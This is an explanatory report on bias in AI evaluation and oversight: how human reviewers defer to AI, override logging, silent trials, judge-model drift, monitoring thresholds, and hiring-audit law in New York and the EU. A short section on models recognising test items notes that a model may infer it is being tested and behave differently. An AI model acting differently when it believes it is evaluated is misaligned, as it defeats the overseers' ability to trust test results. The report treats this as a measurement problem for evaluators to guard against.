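Much of the discussion of automation bias comes from medicine. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, examined ten reviews published between 2020 and 2025, six of them about fields such as radiology, endoscopy and dentistry. The reviews usually describe AI as a support tool, with the clinician keeping final responsibility, and warn of over-reliance, falling vigilance and lost skills. But none was a systematic review, and they do little to synthesize tests of possible remedies. The paper's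 search left out the main computer-science databases, so it may have missed some experiments. Even so, a hospital can't cite this literature as evidence that its doctors will catch a biased system.

Explanations are the remedy people suggest most readily, since an expert who sees the AI's reasons should be able to spot bad ones. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though the effect depended on the type of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found explanations more valuable on difficult tasks. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) found that people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. Explanations may therefore reduce over-reliance when they help people notice bias, but could increase it if they only make the advice sound reasonable.

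A better AI can also make its human reviewers perform worse. Kaya and Bogers describe experiments by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

### Who should review

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must act before the system can proceed, from one "on the loop", who watches and may step in. A person in the loop may still approve a decision without checking it. A doctor who has 30 seconds per case is in practice on the loop, and the hospital should plan for that.

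The reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the case without the AI, and the time and authority to reject its answer. For the hospital's antidepressant chatbot, the reviewer should be a clinician who prescribes these drugs, and some conversations also need someone who knows the patient's dialect. Experts who helped set the system's target shouldn't be its only reviewers, because they will tend to share its assumptions.

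Choosing better experts may matter less than improving the procedure they follow. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. Kaya and Bogers suggest this is because all the recruiters used the same search engine, which hid the same information from them.

Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI and found signs of deskilling, particularly among junior staff. The interviews can't show how common this is, since the researchers recruited only people who used AI and most of those they approached didn't take part. A simple precaution is to give every reviewer some cases without AI each week, which also shows how well they do alone.

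### Whether the expert answers first

A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose an AI wrongly clears 5% of ill patients in group A and 15% in group B. A doctor rechecks everyone it clears and, working independently, would miss 10% of the ill ones. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer without a real check in a share *f* of cases, the share of ill patients whom both miss is

$$\text{missed}_g = m_g\,\bigl[f + 0.1(1-f)\bigr]$$

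where *m_g* is the AI's own miss rate for the group.

| How often the doctor simply accepts the AI's answer | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| Half the time | 2.8% | 8.3% | 5.5 points |
| 80% of the time | 4.1% | 12.3% | 8.2 points |

A fully independent doctor removes nearly all of the AI's 10-point gap, but most of the gap still affects patients if the doctor usually defers to the AI. Even the first row is optimistic, because the patients an AI misses are often hard for doctors too.

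The natural way to protect the expert's independence is to have them record an answer before seeing the AI's, then decide whether to change it. This recommendation rests more on reasoning than on evidence, since neither hiring study tested it. The expert must also work through every case, which removes much of the time saved, and may then keep the first answer even when the AI is right. A team that can't do this for every case can do it for a random tenth of them, plus those where a mistake would do the most harm.

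Experts who score a calibration set shouldn't see the judge's scores at all.

### What the expert sees

An expert who answers before the AI does can still depend on it. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they had the final say, but they also used generative AI to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter who uses an AI-written rubric to assess an AI-written summary is judging the candidate only on what the AI included.

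So the expert should get the original material, such as the full conversation with the patient, and a person should write the criteria. If the workload makes summaries unavoidable, the team can have some experts judge a sample of cases from the summaries and others judge the same cases from the originals. If the gap between patient groups is larger in the judgments based on summaries, that suggests the summaries leave out something that matters more for one group.

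The expert should also know where the system tends to fail. A warning such as "This chatbot misses drugs that patients describe in their own words" gives a doctor something to look for, which a general warning about bias doesn't.

### How to record overrides

An override occurs when the expert rejects the AI's answer. Many teams count overrides, but a rate of 2% could mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. The record is much more useful if it includes the expert's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer.

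| Expert's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the expert |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The expert resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the expert |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The expert rejected good advice |

The team needs a later outcome or an independent panel to decide which answers were right. It should then compare error rates by group, because overrides can create a gap that the AI didn't have. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 60 good applicants from each of two groups, and reviewers reinstate 40 from group A but only 20 from group B. Group B is left with 40 wrongful rejections and group A with 20. Something similar may have happened in a hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019), described by Kaya and Bogers. The AI's shortlists were balanced by gender, but in some professions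 the people choosing from them still had strong preferences.

The record should also include a short reason for each override and the time spent on the case. The reasons show whether reviewers apply a rule to only one group. Very short times on difficult cases suggest that reviewers are approving automatically, though experts can also decide quickly.

### How to test the reviewers

Evaluators need a long time to learn from ordinary records whether reviewers catch errors, because a good system makes few. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers would have got 80 of those right without it. Evaluators can use only those 80 cases to check whether the AI misled reviewers, which is too few for a precise comparison between groups.

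The team can instead plant errors. It adds hidden items, as it does for raters, and attaches wrong AI advice to some of them. The items should be finished cases, so that the advice can't affect a real patient or applicant. Reviewers should know that the items exist but not which ones they are. With 50 planted errors per group, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test can reveal a serious problem but not a small gap.

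A swap test directly measures how much the AI's advice influences reviewers. The team randomly assigns reviewers to see the same case with the AI recommending either approval or rejection, then subtracts one approval rate from the other. A difference of zero means the advice had no effect, and 100 points means reviewers always followed it. The 81 and 71 points in Wilson and colleagues' experiment are differences of this kind. Good reviewers should take good advice, so a high figure isn't always bad. The test therefore works best on cases where a competent expert wouldn't need the AI.

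Planted errors should go in both directions and include some that run against stereotypes, because people in that experiment readily accepted the unfamiliar kind. For patients with limited literacy, a hospital might plant some advice that is too cautious and some that is too careless. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the hospital can give them more time per case or have them answer before seeing the chatbot's advice, and then test them again. Until reviewers catch more, the hospital should judge the chatbot by its error rates before review.

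## Trial runs before release and monitoring afterwards

A system that passes every test on stored cases can still fail with new patients and busy staff, so some organisations release AI tools in stages. A committee at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, keeps a register of the group's clinical algorithms and reviews each one at set checkpoints. The scheme covered 52 models when Duke published it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

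### Duke's four stages

Gadhoumi and colleagues describe the stages. The last column lists biases that a team can usually see for the first time at each one.

| Stage | What happens | Biases it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | The team tests the system on past records. | Different error rates on stored cases, or a target that fails for one group |
| Silent evaluation | The system runs on live cases, but staff don't see its output. | Gaps caused by current patients, equipment or missing data |
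| Effectiveness evaluation | A few staff use the system, and the team compares it with existing practice. | Staff following or overriding the system more often for one group |
| General deployment | Staff use it widely, and the team monitors it. | Gaps in small groups, slow drift, and effects of the system's own decisions |

In 2022, *The silent trial* described a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. These figures measure only overall performance, but splitting the results of such a trial by age could reveal a model that fails only for the youngest infants.

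Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the outcomes the team checks it against. The hospital evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the AI's results from radiologists, which ruled out automation bias. But a silent trial can't show how staff will use the system. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* warns that both over-reliance on AI and distrust of new technology can distort its measured performance. The team can first check for both problems in the small-scale stage.

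A chatbot is harder to run silently, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. The hospital could give the chatbot past conversations between patients and nurses and score the reply it would have sent at each point, but this tests only one reply at a time. The hospital can test longer conversations only in the small-scale stage, which should deliberately include enough patients with limited literacy. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that trials at a single site usually have too few older or minority patients for firm conclusions.

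Many tools do not go through the later stages, and neither did any of the repairs that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary widely in their methods and lack clear guidelines.

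Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form, asks for fairness results from new cases, a list of measures to monitor, and the conditions for updating or retiring the tool. For tools already in use, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) asks for a monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and adoption. It also asks for a conclusion on fairness but doesn't specifically require the report to give results by group, so a hospital that borrows the form should add that requirement.

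### What changes after release

The patient population may change, for instance when the hospital opens a clinic in a district where many patients speak another language. Users' habits change too, and doctors who checked every recommendation in the first month may approve them automatically by the sixth. The supplier may update the model behind the chatbot or the one behind the judge.

A new judge can raise some scores and lower others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If one patient group received weaker replies on average, such an update would widen the gap in scores between that group and others, even though no reply had changed.

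Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A hospital that switched to a judge like this would see the score gap between its groups nearly disappear, and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

Zhang and Yang propose that teams run a check of about 200 judge calls before switching to a new version of a judge. The old and new versions both score a fixed set of items of known quality. The team shouldn't use the new version if more than half of its scores are identical, or if it scores good and bad items too similarly. If the two versions' rankings differ more than the rankings from one version scoring the items twice, the team should keep the old version or rescore everything. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, recalibration is enough.

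The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the rule needs more testing. In a later trial, the rule correctly detected that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but the shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the fixed set, compared with 0.73 on a larger sample.

### Separating system drift from judge drift

After release, the team can keep a fixed set of old replies and regularly have the current judge score them again. Because the replies stay the same, a consistent change in their scores comes from the judge. For example, a hospital could compare the scores from January with those from June.

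| Average score | Proficient literacy | Limited literacy |
|---|---|---|
| New replies in January | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| New replies in June | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Frozen replies, scored in January | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| The same frozen replies, scored in June | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Change due to the judge | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Remaining change | 0 | −0.2 |

The gap grew from 0.1 to 0.5 points. Half of that increase came from the judge, which now gives lower scores to the replies that patients with limited literacy receive. The other half came from the chatbot or from a change in what patients ask. To find out which, the hospital can send January's questions to June's chatbot and have the current judge score the answers. If these new answers score as well as the frozen replies do now, the questions have changed.

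If each group has 200 frozen replies and individual score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the estimate of the judge's contribution to the gap has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. The frozen replies also need to resemble current ones, since a new judge may shift the scores of good and bad replies by different amounts.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the comparison using 200 human-scored items. After every fifth new reply, the judge rescores one of these items. A quality test checks for a fall in the quality of new replies, and a judge test checks for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the judge test raises an alarm first, or within 300 replies of the quality test's alarm, the program attributes the problem to the judge.

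Li simulated streams of replies using real judges' scores. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the judge alarm in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 human-scored items, rescored a quarter as often, the switch triggered the alarm in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made quality appear to fall. The program correctly attributed the apparent drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other.

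When the program reports that the judge has changed, the system's quality may have fallen too. Half of those runs also contained a real fall in quality, but the program is designed to report only the judge in such cases because the changed judge makes the quality scores unreliable. The team then has to check recent replies with the old judge or with human raters. Li's set-up cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every reply. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines.

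### Outcomes for selected people only

A judge's scores are available for every reply, but real outcomes are often known for only some cases. A firm learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a hiring system screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
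|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 200 |
| Suitable among those selected | 320 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Rejected | 600 | 800 |
| Suitable among those rejected | 180 (30%) | 340 (42.5%) |

The system rejected 36% of the suitable applicants from group A and 68% of those from group B, but the firm sees only the first two rows, where the system looks equally accurate for both groups.

Reviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants would reveal the problem. A sample of 200 from each group would give a margin of error of about 9 points on the 12.5-point difference in the last row. At 15 minutes per application, reviewing all 400 would take 100 hours.

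A reviewer's opinion still doesn't show how a rejected applicant would have performed. The firm could find out by hiring a few rejected applicants at random, but in this example most of them would be unsuitable. A bank that lent to a few rejected applicants at random would lose money on bad loans. The method is easier to justify when a hospital offers extra care to a few randomly chosen patients whom the system did not select, since this mainly takes staff time.

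### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 60 in each would get worse without extra care. The extra care prevents half of these cases in group A but only a quarter in group B, whose patients wait longer for an interpreter. As a result, 30 flagged patients get worse in group A and 45 in group B. The system's predictions were equally good for both groups, but from the records it seems to raise more false alarms for group A. If the hospital retrains the system on these records, the system will underestimate the risk for group A, and the hospital will not notice that group B gets worse care.

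*AI as an intervention* recommends judging a system by whether using it improves patients' outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. It is cheaper to start with a silent evaluation, in which the system makes predictions that can't affect care, but the results become outdated.

The hospital can also hide the output from staff in a random 5% of cases. This keeps a small group unaffected by the predictions for comparison, but those patients may miss out on useful care, so it's hard to defend once the hospital knows the system helps. Alternatively, the hospital can introduce the system one ward at a time, in random order. This only delays the benefit, but differences between wards make the comparison less precise.

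### Models that recognise test items

Monitoring real use also helps because a model may behave differently in a test. Zhang and Yang checked whether AI judges recognised the proposals they were scoring, and used the proposals' titles to verify recognition. The newer Qwen model recognised 29% and the older one 12%. The two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better, so recognition may not be the reason for the larger difference.

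Asking a model whether it recognises an item isn't enough, since Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals in 36% of cases where it couldn't back up the claim. The study measured familiarity with particular items. A model might also infer from a prompt's style that it is being tested, and writing new items wouldn't prevent that. A team can base its test items on recent real conversations, with identifying details removed, and compare each group's test scores with its scores in ordinary use.

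### Setting alert thresholds

Checking many groups every month produces many false alarms. Suppose the hospital watches 20 groups, scores 100 replies a month from each, and normally finds that 10% are bad. If 16 or more bad replies trigger an alert, each group will have a false alarm in about 4% of months by chance alone. Across all 20 groups, that makes nearly ten false alarms a year, and a 56% chance of at least one in any month.

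Raising the limit to 23 keeps the risk of any false alarm in a year below 3%. But if one group's rate of bad replies doubles to 20%, the alert goes off in only 26% of months, compared with 87% at the lower limit.

A second sample is a better solution. If the hospital draws a fresh sample of 100 whenever it finds at least 16 bad replies, and acts only when the fresh sample also contains at least 16, it can expect one false alarm every two or three years. It would still confirm a doubled rate in 76% of months. The extra samples would require scoring about 1,000 more replies a year when nothing is wrong.

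In Li's simulations, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that new scores will be worse than normal, with an alarm if the stake grows 300-fold. If quality hasn't fallen, the bets can't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 1 in 300. With 30 such tests, one for each combination of topic and criterion, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

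Combining the groups would avoid multiple tests but could hide the problem. A mild decline in a single topic never triggered Li's alarm when the topics were combined, though separate tests could detect it. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* describes a similar problem with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. They looked accurate on average for decades while they mismeasured low oxygen in Black patients.

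Whether an alert catches a decline depends on the baseline as well as the limit. If the hospital compares each month only with the previous one, a system that loses one percentage point of accuracy a month will never trigger a three-point alert, although it loses 12 points in a year. *AEGIS*, a scheme for medical AI that changes after release, avoids this by combining a minimum level of performance with a fixed reference. Depending on which limit a new version fails, the scheme can approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds regularly and after major updates. Recalibration is sensible for a new judge, but the team shouldn't lower the minimum just because the system got worse.

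Some monitors block individual outputs. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (2025), Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues describe software that rejects cases unlike the training data, and warn that it can discard correct predictions. This may happen more often for groups that were rare in the training data, so the team should count rejections by group.

### Who can stop the system

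*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests asking an organisation's leaders who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down. Many may have no good answer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

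A committee like Duke's can weigh the evidence carefully, but it may not meet for weeks. A hospital should therefore let a named clinician on duty pause the chatbot without asking the supplier or the committee. The committee should then decide whether to restart it. If a single reply could have seriously harmed a patient, the clinician shouldn't have to wait for a statistical alert before pausing the chatbot.

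*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical AI, includes an automatic "circuit breaker" that reduces what the system may do without human approval. This is faster than waiting for a person, but a false alarm interrupts care as well as wasting staff time. If a gap is confirmed, the hospital could send conversations with patients who have limited literacy to a nurse first and keep the chatbot running for everyone else. The hospital needs enough nurses for this before release, or the patients whom the chatbot serves worst will also have to wait longer than everyone else.

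## Outside audits, standards and legal duties

A hospital that judges whether its own chatbot is fair enough to keep has a reason to be lenient. An outside auditor has less reason to be, and some laws now require an outside audit. But an auditor has a client, limited data and a choice of measures, so an audit can add its own evaluator-induced bias.

### How an auditor can bias the result

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied published audits of hiring tools and found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

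Published audit results can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool selects women at 0.78 times the rate of men, and auditors' results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.05 because they make different reasonable choices about dates, jobs and exclusions. One auditor has a 34% chance of reporting 0.80 or more. A company that commissions three independent audits and publishes the highest result has a 72% chance of publishing 0.80 or more. Gerchick and colleagues call this practice "opinion shopping". Requiring companies to register each audit before it starts would make it harder, because the register would show which audits were never published.

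Auditors also depend on the company for data. An auditor who receives only a table of totals can't run a swap test or check how the company recorded people's groups. A model's internals are often commercially sensitive, but a company can let an auditor run any test through an interface that hides them.

Auditors can also make a client look better by choosing which groups to compare and which measures to use. A law that fixes both in advance limits this, but every audit then misses the same problems.

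### A checklist for prediction studies

A published checklist also limits an auditor's freedom and makes disagreements easier for others to see. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) developed *PROBAST+AI*, a checklist with four domains for models that predict health outcomes, through three rounds of expert surveys and a consensus meeting.

| Domain | One of its questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Did the rules for including and excluding people leave a representative dataset? |
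| Predictors (the model's inputs) | Would staff have this information at the moment they use the model? |
| Outcome | Did the people who assessed the outcome do so without knowing the predictors? |
| Analysis | Did the researchers keep training data out of the test data? |

The checklist has 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation, where bias means systematic error in the model's measured performance. It assesses the two separately, and the results can differ because even a well-built model can be tested in a way that overstates its performance.

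In a hypothetical study, researchers build a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month. 10% of patients do. The researchers duplicate the records of returning patients until these make up half the data, then test the model on data balanced in the same way. It catches 80% of returning patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

For development, reviewers use the checklist to check whether the researchers recalibrated the model after balancing the data. For evaluation, they check whether the researchers tested it on data that hadn't been balanced. The researchers tested it only on balanced data, so the risk of bias is high. In that test, 89% of flagged patients return, but among ordinary patients only 47% of those flagged would.

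The researchers also excluded everyone without a regular family doctor because those records had gaps. The data are therefore not representative, and the model may work worst for the people left out.

The checklist separately rates applicability, which is how well the study fits the assessor's own purpose. A study of how well the medical-cost algorithm predicts costs could have a low risk of bias, but a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients should still record a serious concern about applicability.

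Moons and colleagues say they built fairness into the questions throughout their checklist. But none of the 34 questions, as worded, requires results by group, so an assessor could complete the form without noticing a difference between groups. It is safer to answer each question once for the whole study and again for each group. The checklist also covers only prediction models, so an audit of a chatbot's free-text replies would need extra questions about the raters or the judge scoring them.

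### What New York City's audits calculate

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in New York City to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement.

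If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio.

An audit that compares the share of each group scoring above the median can miss a gap at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with averages that differ by 0.2 standard deviations. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will interview 11.7% of one group and 8.3% of the other, a ratio of 0.70. The audit would report 0.85, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold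 of 0.8, even though the ratio for interviews is below it.

Small groups can produce the opposite error, because the highest and lowest selection rates are partly due to chance. If seven racial groups have 50 applicants each and every applicant has a 50% chance of being selected, the lowest impact ratio will typically be about 0.68. The required figures don't include a margin of error, so readers can't tell from them how much the ratio could vary by chance.

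The audits leave out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may omit the ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the name "disparate impact audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender. Because the audits compare selection rates, they also can't show whether the tool wrongly rejects good applicants from one group more often than from another.

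The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. If there isn't enough historical data, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which applicants' scores came from a random-number function, which gives every group roughly the same rate whatever the tool does.

### Applicants with no recorded group

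Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how much this could change the results. If *a* people from a group applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

on the assumption that all the unlabelled applicants belong to that group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. With another 50 applicants of unknown sex, it could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

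By this method, 70% of the published impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

They recommend that audits also report how many of the unlabelled applicants advanced. Even if an audit reported that 22 of the 50 advanced, the ratio for women could still be 0.53, because those 22 might all be men and the other 28 all women. Asking a random sample of the unlabelled applicants for their sex would narrow the range of possible ratios much more.

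### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city kept no public collection. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. This software often screens applicants automatically, but not always in a way the law covers. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

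A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law doesn't cover an employer if human managers play the main part in the decision. This exemption relies on managers to correct the tool, but they may simply follow its biased advice. The exemption probably also makes published audit results look better than the results for hiring tools in general, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered.

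The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible. The agency had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency's reviewers hadn't used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

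The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections could reveal missing or faulty audits, but audits still wouldn't have to cover the groups and measures that the law omits.

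### The EU's new dates and its rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including a requirement that providers look for and correct harmful bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
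| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption could discourage repairs, since a repair that significantly changes the design would bring an old system under the full rules.

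The regulation also adds Article 4a, which concerns "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age aren't among them, so a team can usually compare men with women without relying on this article. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to look for bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It creates no new duty for them to test for bias.

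A team may use such data only where strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the stricter one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main conditions are these:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The team limits reuse of the data, replaces names with codes or uses similar protection, and controls and documents access.
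- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The team deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The team's records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by others makes outside audits harder. On a strict reading, a hospital can't give an auditor data on its patients' ethnic origins. It could run the auditor's program itself and hand over the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the hospital's labels. A contractor working under the hospital's instructions might not count as another party, but courts or regulators will have to settle that.

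Deletion also conflicts with monitoring. A hospital that corrects a gap in January and deletes the ethnicity data can't check in June whether the gap has returned for the same patients. It would need to justify collecting the data again.

### The draft standard on bias

The Act describes duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The standard for managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the standards bodies have adopted it and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a company can use the draft as guidance but not as proof of compliance.

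Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that problems with standards helped push back the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The amended Act requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the Act and existing product laws, so that companies need to follow only one set.

### Other rules in the United States

The US has no comparable national law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) says that states and cities have enacted few AI laws, all limited in reach, despite many bills. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) reports that California regulators are paying closer attention to hiring tools. The New York State bills that Fisher Phillips describes would apply to employers that New York City's law doesn't cover, and would let applicants sue a tool's developers and vendors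 as well as the employer.

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require any action when an audit shows a large gap. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, whether or not an employer has published an audit, and a separate body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces it in the city.

### Whether audits only certify paperwork

Most of the evidence from New York supports the critics. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, auditors can satisfy it with data that give no information about the tool, and the city rarely noticed faults. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version didn't report the number of applicants in each group. In such cases, an audit may do harm by reassuring applicants and buyers without good reason.

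Yet companies also published unfavorable figures. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The law requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out whose group was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues needed those numbers to calculate their bounds. Without published audits to recheck, the Comptroller could not have shown how weak the city's checks were.

Disclosure therefore worked best where the law required a specific number. Even there, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition if the auditor divides by the highest rate. A regulator could easily catch such errors by recalculating the figures. This evidence does not show whether publishing gaps makes hiring fairer, because neither Gerchick and colleagues nor the Comptroller compared hiring before and after the law.

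### What an evaluation report must contain

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. The table combines several of them with what an outsider needs for an evaluation that uses raters or judges.

| The report gives | An outsider can then check |
|---|---|
| The system's name, version and date of first use, and the judge's version and instructions | Whether the evaluation covers the system now in use |
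| The goal, the reference standard and who chose them | Whether the target fails for one group |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor had, and any other audits of the same system | Conflicts of interest and opinion shopping |
| The source and dates of the cases, every exclusion, and each organisation's share of pooled data | Whether the cases resemble the people affected |
| Counts of cases, results and errors for each group, not only ratios | The arithmetic, the margins of error and other measures of the gap |
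| The number of people with no recorded group, and their results | How far missing labels could change the gap |
| The cut-off in real use, and results at several others | Whether the gap is larger where decisions fall |
| The evaluator's error rates for each group, and the number of human labels behind them | Whether the gap could come from the scoring |
| The plan, its date, and every group and measure tested | Whether the auditor picked favourable results |
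| Results before and after human review | Whether reviewers shrink the gap or widen it |
| The limit that triggers action, and the person responsible | Whether anyone acted on the findings |

The counts are the most useful item, because readers can recalculate almost everything else from them. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate didn't match the applicant and selection counts beside it. Very small counts can identify individuals, so the public version may have to hide some counts. The regulator should still receive the full table, as far as privacy law allows.

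Each report also needs a permanent web address and a format that computers can read. Some employers in New York posted their new audit over the old one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old audit could no longer tell whether the gap had grown.
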